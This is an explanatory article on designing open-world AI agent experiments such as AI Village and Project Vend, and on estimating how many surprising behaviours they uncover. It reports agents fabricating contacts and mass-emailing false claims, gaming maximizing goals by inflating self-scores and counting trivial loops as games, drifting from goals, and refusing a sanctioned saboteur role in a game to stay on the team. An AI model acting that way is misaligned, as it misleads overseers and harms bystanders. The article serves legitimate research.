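# Designing open-world AI agent experiments to find surprising behavior

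## What an open-world agent experiment is and what counts as a surprise

An open-world agent experiment is a long, loosely specified trial in which AI agents deal with real services, people or money. The agents might run a shop, raise money for charity or try to get an app into Apple's App Store. Researchers study the trial mainly by reading what the agents did. Most AI testing instead uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring and cover only what their designers thought to include. Some researchers run open-world trials partly to see behavior that nobody thought to test for. Such trials are new. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes ten examples, the earliest from February 2025, and gives reported costs ranging from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars.

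### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text, puts out text and stops. An agent is a language model running in a loop that lets it take actions with tools, see the results and act again. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes this loop in the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the research group AI Digest. Software sends the model a prompt about its situation. The model replies in a set format that picks one tool from a menu, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing text or posting a message to the group chat. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt containing it. The cycle repeats until the experiment ends.

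The scaffold is the software around the model: its prompt, tools, memory and the rules for when it acts. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the scaffold has to manage its memory. After every 40 actions, the Village software prompts the agent to write down whatever it chooses to keep. Those notes go at the end of a memory file, and the agent starts a fresh session with the file in its prompt. The agent loses whatever it left out unless another agent mentions it, or the agent searches the Village's history or comes across its own old work.

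Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes between scaffolding, which is the instructions and tool descriptions a model works from, and the harness, which is the code that calls the model and decides when to stop. It also notes that many products use "harness" for both. One word for both is enough for reading an experiment, because what matters is that the same model can behave very differently with a different prompt, tool set or memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concludes that anyone evaluating an agent is evaluating the model and harness together. Attributing an agent's odd behavior to the model is therefore a hypothesis, since the harness may have contributed to it.

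### What makes a trial open-world

Kapoor and colleagues place evaluations on a gradient from single questions and answers to open-world evaluations, based on five dimensions. Openness is whether the agent works among live users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox sealed off from them. Complexity and duration is whether the task would take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on each other. The third dimension is the number of tasks, and open-world evaluations have only one or a handful, few enough to inspect closely. Human intervention is whether people may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The last dimension, method of evaluation, is whether researchers judge trials by reading the logs in depth or reduce them to one aggregate score.

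No single dimension determines whether an experiment is open-world. Anthropic's Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream of a model playing a video game, took place in a sandbox, yet Kapoor and colleagues count it as open-world because it was one long task with human intervention and qualitative assessment. They are more hesitant to count Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser. That work involved real software, but its main purpose was to ship fixes, and they count such deployments only when someone has systematically and publicly documented the agent's role.

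Their paper is about measuring the upper bound of capability, meaning the most an agent can do under favorable conditions, as a warning of what may soon be common. A search for unexpected behavior uses the same kind of trial but should make several decisions differently. One is when to intervene, where an intervention is any human action during a run that helps, corrects, redirects or stops an agent. Clearing incidental obstacles makes sense when measuring an upper bound. But the way an agent responds to an obstacle may be the surprising behavior researchers want to see, and they can't observe it if someone clears the obstacle first.

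In their own first trial, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was under evaluation, reasoning that a success demonstrates the capability whether or not the agent knew. They add that evaluation awareness (a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested) mainly threatens tests of alignment, where a model may behave differently under observation. A search for surprising behavior has the same weakness, so telling the agent does more harm there than in a capability test. But not telling the agent may not solve the problem. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that by late 2025 the Village's agents more often assumed they were in training or evaluation, even though their websites and emails were real.

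A capability test also needs a stated criterion for success, whereas an open-world experiment can produce plenty of unpredicted behavior even if the agents never reach their goal. The logs therefore matter more. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for reading them partly because evaluators cannot anticipate everything an agent will do.

### Four recurring experiments

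AI Digest has run the AI Village since April 2025. Models from several developers each get a computer with internet access and share a group chat, and the staff regularly set them a new open-ended goal. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. It had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

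In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The customers were employees paying real money, but the email tool was staged and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues put six agents on isolated virtual machines in February 2026. Four ran the model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, chat on Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

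Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a series of open-world evaluations. In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's review. In a later trial, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors graded the results.

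These are case studies with different purposes. CRUX measures capability, while Agents of Chaos looks for vulnerabilities. They all include few controlled comparisons. The Village's staff have tried a few of its goals with a single agent, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two tasks with a different model and scaffold, which is more checking than most such projects do.

### Surprise depends on who was expecting what

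The definition of surprise comes from digital evolution, an older field in which computer programs evolve by copying, variation and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers in that field. It defines surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. It also stresses that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience, so the same behavior can surprise one observer and not another.

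*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) reviews 18 ways to quantify surprise. In one of the best known, Shannon surprise, an outcome to which the observer had given probability *p* scores −log₂ *p* bits, so a fair coin landing heads scores 1 and a one-in-a-thousand event scores about 10. The formula is of little direct use here because it needs a probability assigned before the event, and an outcome that nobody imagined had none, except as a share of "something else".

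Memory is a poor guide to whether a result was surprising, because people overestimate afterwards how predictable an event was. Lehman and colleagues call this hindsight bias and ask readers to trust the experimenters' own reports of having been surprised. That seems fair for a collection of laboratory folklore, but it is harder to accept when the experimenters also gain attention from strange results. A better safeguard is for the experimenters to write down, before the run, what they expect the agents to do and how badly it might go. Surprising behavior is then behavior that they did not predict, judged against that list where possible. The list covers only their own expectations, so an outsider might still have predicted what they did not.

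Behavior that nobody had imagined is probably the rarest kind of surprise. The nearest case in these experiments may be Project Vend's shopkeeping agent, which promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not say exactly what triggered the episode. But people already knew that language models make things up, so a sceptic could count the promise as another example of that.

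Far more often, a known weakness turns out to be unexpectedly severe or takes an unexpected form. During an event-planning goal in the Village, OpenAI's model o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Models were already known to invent facts by 2025. The harm came from the other agents accepting the false list, which spread to all of them and used up more than eight hours. On other goals, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing fabricated claims, and the only checkmates in a chess tournament came from agents using the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves. Tekofsky writes that all such incidents "could have been foreseen", but that it is hard to predict how severe a failure will be or what form it will take. This is probably right, and it means the experiments are still useful, because a developer who knows only that models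 fabricate has little idea whether to guard against a wrong footnote or a mass mailing.

An apparent surprise can also come from a broken tool. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely acted on their own initiative and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions. Early in the study, scheduled jobs, one of the two mechanisms that let an agent start work unprompted, often failed to run, until a software upgrade on February 10 fixed them. But they also observed throughout the study that agents seldom set up such jobs unless an owner directed them to. The fault is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though a short study with an upgrade in the middle cannot cleanly separate the effect of the fault from the agents' own passivity.

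According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a benchmark task, the task is usually broken. An open-world experiment often consists of one run, a single continuous trial from a fresh starting state. One run can't show that pattern, so someone has to test the tools by hand. An agent can also mistake its own errors for faults in its tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model in the Village, kept misclicking and recorded the misses in its memory as system bugs.

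Finding a technical fault does not always fully explain a surprising result. Kozobarich recounts a Village game with hidden saboteurs in which a technical failure led the other agents to vote one agent out. A staff member explained the next day that the failure had been real. The other agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded the incident in its memory as a false claim of platform issues. The fault explains the original vote but not how the agents responded to the correction.

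### What a single sighting can establish

An existence proof shows that a behavior can happen, but not how often. Tekofsky calls the Village an "existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Shapira and colleagues explain that one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. They did not set out to estimate failure rates.

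Researchers can also use a surprising incident to decide what to count. After noticing that agents made false claims without any stated intent to deceive, the Village team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the models' written reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so. Probably no one would have run that search without the earlier incidents. This count comes from one village, so it is weak evidence of how often the same models would do this elsewhere.

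A single run can't establish how often a behavior occurs. If a behavior appears in the only run, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for its probability per run is 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the researchers chose the behavior before looking, when in practice they report what caught their eye. Early events in a run also shape later ones, so a repeat could end differently. The Village has almost always had one instance of each model, with one accumulated memory, and Tekofsky leaves open whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have come to blame the system in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues caution that a one-off success, too, may be little guide to a typical attempt. A lack of reports is even weaker evidence about how often a behavior occurs, since Binksmith admits that the Village's own staff do not investigate or notice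 a great deal of what happens there.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) raises a harder objection by comparing research on AI scheming with the earlier attempt to teach apes language, which generated great excitement and then failed because of researcher bias, lax methods and no clear idea of what would count as evidence. It recommends relying less on anecdotes, using control conditions and avoiding unwarranted talk of mental states. The objection applies most strongly to claims about motive. The logs show that agents tried to send about 300 emails, but an intent to deceive has to be inferred, and one run seldom provides enough evidence for that.

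### Six choices and what they cost

The designer of an open-world experiment has to make six choices: what goal the agents have, how much structure and permission the scaffold gives them, whether they all run one developer's model or a mixture, who may talk to them, what is at stake in money, customers or public platforms, and how long the run lasts. Any of these choices can change the yield, which is the number of distinct surprising behaviors that the experiment produces and its observers notice.

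An experiment's yield has to be weighed against the interpretability of its results, its cost, and harm to bystanders. Interpretability here means how well one can tell what caused an observed behavior, not the study of a model's internal workings. In June 2026 Binksmith put the Village's computing and infrastructure costs at about $10,000 a month. Bystanders are people who are affected by the agents but never agreed to take part, such as the strangers who received the Village's unsolicited emails. The twenty researchers in Agents of Chaos were visitors, who knew they were dealing with AI agents.

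One decision can change several of these at once. Until August 2025, any viewer could post in the Village's group chat, and people helped the agents when they got stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Closing the chat made the staff more confident that the agents' strategies were their own, but it also removed a steady source of unplanned events.

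## How runs, variety and budget determine the number of discoveries

Researchers who want more discoveries can run an experiment more times, redesign it so that unusual behavior becomes more likely, or read more of the logs. They can compare the three options with a simple probability model. The probabilities below are examples, because nobody knows how often most surprising behaviors occur, but they show why repetition alone gets expensive.

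### A model of yield

Let *qᵢ* be the probability that behavior *i* both occurs in a run and comes to someone's attention. If the runs are independent and *qᵢ* stays the same, the chance of missing the behavior in all *n* runs is (1 − *qᵢ*)ⁿ. Adding up the chances of not missing each behavior gives the expected number of distinct behaviors found:

E(*n*) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *qᵢ*)ⁿ]

Only the runs have to be independent of each other. Two behaviors can be correlated within a run, as when an agent invents a list of contacts and then emails them. This doesn't change the sum, because expected values add whether or not the events are related.

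If three behaviors have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 per run, ten runs find 1.75 of them on average. The most common one almost certainly turns up, the middle one has a 65% chance and the rarest has a 10% chance. A hundred runs raise the average to 2.63. At $1,000 a run, about what the CRUX iPhone app trial cost, the extra 90 runs cost $90,000 and add less than one behavior on average.

Suppose instead that a new design raises the probability of the rarest behavior from 0.01 to 0.1. Ten runs, costing $10,000, would then have a 65% chance of producing it at least once. The old design would need about 105 runs, or $105,000, for the same chance. The advantage is smaller if all three behaviors count. Ten runs of the new design would produce an average of 2.30 different behaviors, which would take about 38 runs with the old design. A redesign may also make other behaviors rarer. If the probability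 of the middle behavior fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at the same time, the expected total would be the same as with the old design.

The probability *qᵢ* is the chance that the behavior occurs multiplied by the chance that someone notices it when it does. If a behavior occurs in 20% of runs and reviewers catch it 50% of the time, *q* is 0.1. If they catch it only 10% of the time, *q* falls to 0.02, and the chance of finding it in ten runs drops from 65% to 18%.

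Reviewers of long runs miss things. Kapoor and colleagues say transcripts can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that no single pass is sure to catch everything noteworthy. In their App Store trial, the agent gave Apple an invented phone number, and nobody noticed until a later review. But researchers can read logs long after a run ends. Binksmith announced in June 2026 that AI Digest was releasing more than a year of Village transcripts to researchers, who may find behavior in them that the staff missed. Studying those transcripts costs far less than running the Village for another year.

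### Diminishing returns from one design

Later runs mostly repeat what earlier runs have shown. After *n* runs, the expected number of new behaviors in the next run is Σᵢ *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)ⁿ. With the original three probabilities, this is 0.61 for the first run, 0.044 for the eleventh and 0.0037 for the 101st. At $1,000 a run, a new behavior costs about $1,600 at the start, $23,000 after ten runs and $270,000 after a hundred.

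A discovery curve plots the number of distinct types found against the number of runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 3,211 debates in which several language models discussed a problem over multiple rounds and still got it wrong. Fifty debates contained 80.8% of the detailed failure types, 200 contained 91.9%, 500 contained 95.4% and 2,000 contained 99.2%. Going from 80.8% to 99.2% therefore took 40 times as many debates.

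That curve probably makes discovery look easier than it is in an open-world experiment. The researchers drew up their list of types from the same debates, so a type that never appeared could not be counted as missed. Most of their categories covered at least 5% of the debates, and a category that covers 5% has a 92% chance of appearing in a sample of 50. When human annotators described failures in their own words without seeing the list, 6.6% of the errors they identified fitted none of its detailed types.

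Software testers have far longer discovery curves. They use fuzzers, programs that feed millions of varied inputs to another program to see what breaks. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecological survey of a rainforest, with each input as a specimen and each distinct program behavior as a species. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, then used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs to study how discovery grows with computing power. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again, perhaps by two. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the timestamps of real tests and assumed no overhead, so real testing would need more machines.

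The yield formula produces the same pattern if the probabilities of rare behaviors are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with one behavior at 0.1, one at 0.01, one at 0.001 and so on. Each tenfold increase in runs then adds about one discovery. We don't know whether the behaviors of AI agents are spread out like this. If they are, repeating one design won't find many of them on any realistic budget.

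### Why variety helps

A bug that one fuzzer would take years to find may be easy for another. Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes how a sophisticated fuzzer often runs for many millions of iterations until it seems to have found everything, and the next day someone finds many new bugs with five lines of Python. The article concludes that running two different fuzzers for a month is better than running one for two months. This is a practitioner's judgment rather than the result of a controlled comparison. The reasoning still applies to agents, because an agent's behavior depends on its goal, its scaffold and whoever it interacts with, as well as on its model.

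To see how large the benefit can be, suppose that one behavior has a probability of 0.1 per run under design A and never occurs under design B, while another has the reverse pattern. By the yield formula, ten runs of A find 0.65 behaviors on average, while five runs of each design find 0.82. More generally, the chance of missing a behavior under an even split is the geometric mean of the chances of missing it when all the runs use A and when all use B. Because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, splitting the runs finds at least as many behaviors, on average, as choosing one design by coin toss and using it for every run. Using only the better design may find more, but researchers looking for unexpected behavior seldom know which design is better.

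Running several designs helps more when the designs differ more. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of models and harnesses and found that related combinations shared more kinds of failure, so running two closely related designs is more like running one design twice. But variety also makes results harder to interpret. If no two runs differ in only one way, researchers will struggle to tell what caused a finding.

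### Estimating what has not appeared

Sometimes researchers look for a particular behavior and do not see it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for surgeons in this position, who have performed an operation many times without a certain complication. If the event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the probability *p* at which there is only a 5% chance of seeing *n* cases without the event. The solution is close to 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is very close to −3.

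The rule is meant for *n* above 30. For ten runs, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. A single run without the behavior gives a limit of 95%, which excludes almost nothing. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without the behavior, or $300,000 at $1,000 each. The limit applies to *q*, the chance that the behavior occurs and someone notices it. If reviewers catch the behavior only half the time, the limit on how often it occurs is twice as high.

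The rule of three applies to a single behavior specified beforehand. For behaviors that nobody has thought of, we can use the Good-Turing estimate, which is common in ecology and software testing. When applied to runs, it estimates the expected number of new types of behavior in the next run as about the number of types seen in exactly one run so far, divided by the number of runs, *n*. Types that have appeared in only one run are evidence that others of similar rarity haven't been seen yet.

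The expected number of types that appear in exactly one of *n* runs is Σᵢ *nqᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* nearly gives the expected number of new types in the next run, which has the exponent *n* instead of *n* − 1. For the three behaviors above, the estimate after ten runs averages 0.049, and the true figure is 0.044.

Böhme applied the idea to a fuzzer testing an image-processing library. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had been taken exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would reveal a new path, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the estimated wait for a new one had grown to 15 minutes. A tester can use such figures to decide when to stop.

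An agent researcher could do the same on a much smaller scale. Suppose that after ten runs, four behaviors have appeared in only one run and two in exactly two runs. The next run should produce about 0.4 new behaviors, so at about $1,000 per run, a new one costs about $2,500. A related formula, the Chao2 estimator, gives a lower bound on how many behaviors remain undiscovered. The bound is the square of the first count divided by twice the second, which is 16/4, or four more behaviors.

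Many open-world experiments have only one run, so every behavior observed has been counted in exactly one run. The Good-Turing estimate is then that a second run will produce as many new behaviors as the first, which could be right only if no behavior repeated. A second run of the same design is therefore very useful, because it gives the first indication of which behaviors recur.

Even ten runs don't guarantee an accurate Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is of a new type. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes an error bound for the simpler case in which every observation belongs to exactly one type. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(80)/*n*) of the true probability. For ten observations the bound is about 1.7, which rules nothing out because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,600 observations.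 This is a worst case and the usual error is smaller, but an estimate from a handful of runs is still rough.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to forecast the risk of a behavior in a much larger set. They start with a behavior they can specify, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and a few hundred prompts that might elicit it. For each prompt they estimate the probability of the behavior, which can be above zero even if the behavior never appears in an ordinary test. After a suitable transformation, the ten highest probabilities fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extending the line gives the forecast for the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor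 of ten of the true value.

This is impressive for language models answering single prompts, but it does not transfer easily to long agent runs. At $1,000 a run, 900 runs would cost $900,000. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They tested power-seeking and similar actions with synthetic multiple-choice questions, which they concede may not reflect more open-ended behavior. Most importantly, researchers have to specify the behavior before they can use the method. It is probably more useful after an open-world experiment has found a behavior, when researchers can write hundreds of short scenarios in which it might happen again.

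### Where the comparison with species fails

All these estimates treat runs as independent draws from a fixed population of behaviors, so the Village's 27 agents, which share a run, can't be counted as 27 runs. For example, the agents all came to believe in the same nonexistent list of contacts, but this was one event that spread among them, and counting it once per agent would make it look much more common than it was. The Village's weekly goals aren't independent runs either, because the agents carry their memories from one goal to the next.

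The probability of each behavior also changes over time. AI Digest adds each new leading model to the Village when it comes out, so a behavior that was rare in 2025 may be common in 2026 or have disappeared. Böhme had a mild form of this problem because his fuzzer used its discoveries to choose later inputs. About six hours into the test of the image library, the number of paths seemed to be leveling off at around 3,000. Then the fuzzer suddenly began finding many more, and the eventual estimate was 5,408. The distortion faded as the fuzzer ran out of new discoveries to use. There is less reason to expect it to fade with agents as long as developers keep releasing new models.

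A discovery curve can mislead even when the set of possible behaviors is fixed. Microsoft Research shows that a large group of very rare bugs can have no visible effect on the early part of the curve. Adding 100 behaviors to the three in the example, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run, would raise the expected count after ten runs by only 0.1. A flattened curve therefore shows that the common behaviors have been found, but gives little information about the rare ones.

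Finally, someone has to decide when two behaviors are of the same type. A fuzzer does this automatically by recording which path each input takes. Böhme notes that even expert taxonomists were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee. Agent behavior is even harder to classify. If one agent invents a phone number and another invents a list of contacts, a researcher might count two discoveries or one case of fabrication.

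Huang and colleagues aim to find as many distinct failure types as possible within a fixed budget, so they had to define what makes two failures distinct. They collected 1,244 failures and sorted them by cause, so that stopping before saving a report counts as a different type from trying to save it and failing. This gave 536 types, but the number depends on a setting for how similar the failures in a group must be, and a stricter setting can split one type into several. Human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. This supports the sorting but does not show that 536 is the right number.

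Human classifiers face the same choice. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compares an automatically generated list of behaviors with one that experts made by reading roughly 500 logs from each of three benchmarks. The experts' label "inefficient plan" covered several problems that call for different remedies, including repeatedly switching between paging through search results and starting over. Two experiments can report very different yields from similar behavior. Their yields are comparable only if the same people or software apply the same rules to both sets of logs, preferably without knowing which design produced which.

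### What the experiments cost

The experiments surveyed by Kapoor and colleagues varied widely in cost. A 25-hour run in which an OpenAI model built a design tool cost about $200. A Cloudflare engineer spent about $1,100 over a week having a model reimplement Next.js, a framework for building websites. Nicholas Carlini's experiment at Anthropic, in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, lasted two weeks and cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues found no clear relationship between cost and task difficulty.

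The same survey puts the AI Village's cost at about $50,000 a year. Binksmith's June 2026 figure is $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, for more than 15 agents running 20 hours a week. That is roughly $8 an hour per agent. The AI Village's later FAQ repeats the $10,000 figure but lists an eight-hour day for the agents. Other lines in the FAQ still describe a four-hour day, so the cost is probably out of date too. At $8 an hour, 27 agents working eight hours each weekday would cost about $36,000 a month, though the true figure could be quite different because model prices vary widely.

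These amounts cover computing and infrastructure, not salaries. Three AI Digest staff worked on the Village in 2025, and they probably cost more than the computing. If they can read only a fixed number of hours of logs, doubling the running time halves the share they read and may hardly increase the number of discoveries.

### Whether such experiments deserve the money

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had proposed the idea of the Village to its makers in 2024, argued for spending much more on it. He estimated that running the original four agents continuously would cost $400,000 a year and suggested, as a wild guess, that AI safety funders should give the project $4 million a year. He donated $100,000 himself. His main argument was that the Village shows progress in a way that scores cannot, much as pictures from successive versions of an image generator do. He hoped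 this would teach researchers something new and make the public pay more attention to AI.

One critic objected that $4 million was a lot for what was essentially a good test of capabilities, and would rather have paid people to build tests of alignment. The critic also feared that AI companies would use any good capability test as a target and so make faster progress. Kokotajlo acknowledged the risk but thought that public understanding was worth it. He asked whether, by the same logic, he should urge companies to keep quiet about what their models can do. The critic replied that sharing existing information is different from building a test that companies can run repeatedly. That distinction is fair, but the objection is weaker against the Village as it was then than against benchmarks, because nobody could reduce the Village's results to a score. The objection would be stronger against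 a larger project that ran the same goals repeatedly, which a reliable estimate of yield would require.

Another critic thought $4 million was far too much for a project they saw as one exploration among many. It was 4% of the budget of a community that spends around $100 million a year, which Kokotajlo had used as the basis for his figure. The critic also argued that AI already had plenty of publicity, and that anyone who wanted public pressure for a slowdown could fund campaigners directly. Kokotajlo replied that he expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR, an organization known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. He did not feel strongly about the $4 million, and said he might be biased because the Village was partly his idea.

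A more sympathetic commenter worried that people who saw only a snapshot of agents getting lost in their own documents would conclude that agents were useless. The commenter also asked whether the Village would start looking for misalignment once agents became economically useful. Kokotajlo hoped it would. He thought it would be a mistake for the Village to do only what a company could show in a product demonstration, and he wanted to see the agents make difficult ethical and political decisions.

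Neither side estimated how many distinct discoveries $400,000 or $4 million would produce, and the case for spending either amount depends heavily on how it is spent. Continuous running mostly adds hours of the same experiment, which are likely to yield fewer and fewer discoveries. The same money could pay for a range of different designs and for people to read the logs. But some behaviors may appear only after months of shared history, and short runs would not reveal them, no matter how many were done.

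## Vague, open-ended and unattainable goals

A precise goal specifies what the agent should produce and how someone will check it. An underspecified goal leaves the agent to decide what the words mean, which subgoals to pursue, what methods to use and when to stop. Each decision can reveal a tendency that would stay hidden if the instructions had already specified what to do.

One week in June 2026 involved all four decisions. AI Digest asked the Village's most capable agents to reduce global suffering as much as they could. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), they interpreted this as helping people in medical emergencies. Their subgoals were guides to fourteen topics, such as choking, burns and strokes. Their method was a free website, which they had online within eleven minutes. They chose no stopping point, and spent five days adding features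 such as a dark mode and a 40-page printable edition. When a staff member asked whether the approach was working, they put the site's measured reach at about zero. A request for one page on treating burns would have tested whether the agents could write it, but would not have shown that they would spend a week improving a site with almost no readers. (Claude models write AI Digest's summaries of Village goals, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies.)

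Even a routine task can go wrong without a stopping point. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept replying to emails it had already answered, and they revised the instruction for several days before getting it right.

### Five kinds of goal

A vague goal, such as "Surprise each other!", another Village goal, leaves unclear what would count as achieving it. An open-ended maximizing goal is to increase something, with no level at which to stop. An unattainable goal is beyond the agent's reach. Conflicting goals cannot all be fully satisfied, so the agent has to decide which comes first. A freely chosen goal is one the agent picks itself.

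A goal can be vague, open-ended and unattainable at once. "Reduce global poverty as much as you can", from October 2025, is vague about means, has no point at which to stop, and is unattainable for a handful of agents. If the agents do something odd, we can't tell from the wording alone which of these properties caused it.

### Leaving the assigned goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al.) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. In the Village, the best-documented cases involve OpenAI's models. In August 2025, seven agents had a week to complete as many games as possible. *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* (Binksmith) reports that o3 spent almost the entire week on spreadsheets. When staff told it to follow the goal, it played the number puzzle 2048 for one session and said it would continue, but then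 went straight back to looking for a spreadsheet that probably did not exist. GPT-5 played Minesweeper, but it spent a day and a half of the five days creating a scoresheet and trying to share it.

The loose goal probably isn't the main explanation, since the instruction was fairly clear and the other agents at least tried to play. o3's memory was full of old to-do items about the missing spreadsheet, which it kept treating as current. Arike and colleagues also point out that even well-specified goals can gradually shift. But a loose goal can make drift harder to recognize, since keeping score is a reasonable part of a games contest. How long drift lasts also depends on AI Village's staff, who, according to its FAQ, sometimes step in when agents diverge massively from a goal but often leave them alone to see what happens next.

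Tekofsky reports that o3 and GPT-5 neglected several goals in this way, sometimes for weeks, while GPT-5.2 had not done so by the end of 2025. During a charity fundraiser in 2026, GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor events, which AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) calls a new type of busywork.

The election of January 2026 is harder to judge. Staff asked the agents to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. According to the AI Village team, all the GPT agents ran an infrastructure team for the election instead. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes GPT-5 setting up a timeline and an online ballot form, which nobody published. The agents then voted in the chat, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won a runoff after a three-way tie. The team counts the GPT agents' work as a departure from the goal, although preparing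 a ballot is part of holding an election. It is more surprising that one developer's models all took the same role when every agent had received the same message.

### Maximizing goals

When a goal is to get as much of something as possible, the agent often has to decide what counts. In the same week as the suffering goal, the Village's other agents had to beat as many games as they could. Some wrote programs that solved arithmetic problems in a loop and counted each problem as a completed game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed two million before a staff member objected that arithmetic was not a video game and was not impressive. The agents then switched to real games and had completed sixteen different ones by the end of the week.

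From July 6 to November 6, 2026, AI Digest ran a much longer version, starting with 22 agents that each had something different to maximize. The AI Village team found that many of them spent time reasoning about how to adjust the scoring or the metrics, though they sometimes corrected themselves or each other. AI Digest's summary gives several examples of questionable success. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose goal was to build relationships with other agents, had given itself a score of 98.2. The score fell to about 30 after Claude Opus 4.8 discovered that seven comments DeepSeek-V3.2 had reported were never posted. A tool had been failing silently, which explains the missing comments better than the invented score. A month later, DeepSeek-V3.2 spent nearly seven hours trying to get an email confirmation, then declared its goal "fully achieved" by a method it had made up.

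Claude Opus 5, by contrast, disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures, publicly retracted its mistakes and marked some new results as not counting because they only refined old ones. One possible reason for the difference is that other agents could check a counterexample by running a script, while no comparable check exists for the quality of a relationship. But the two agents also ran different models, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the goal and the model.

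Other agents pursued quantity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with 122,729 pages about animal welfare. This was not very surprising by then, because in April the goal of building an interactive world had already led to what *Build your own interactive world!* (AI Digest, 2026) calls an expansion arms race, with more than 100,000 hidden "secrets". A designer who sets another maximizing goal should expect huge counts and include them in the predictions.

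### Conflicting goals

In early 2026, twelve Village agents had to build a role-playing game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. A saboteur had to slip a reference to eggs into the game without getting caught, because the others could vote it off the team until the next day. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the role. It reasoned that it might get voted out and lose the chance to work on the game, and it also described its refusal as ethical.

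The AI Village team had not expected this. They had written the sabotage into the rules, so they presumably saw it as part of playing, while Sonnet 4.6 treated it as a threat to the building task. Tekofsky compares this reasoning to an AI's refusal to be turned off because that would stop it from achieving its other goals. The case is weak evidence of a stable tendency, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused the next day, but apparently followed Sonnet 4.6's example, and both models played the saboteur without hesitation when they got another chance. A conflict inside a game is still a good design for finding surprising behavior. The expected behavior is explicit, so a refusal is easy to see, and nobody outside the Village gets hurt.

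### Goals the agents choose themselves

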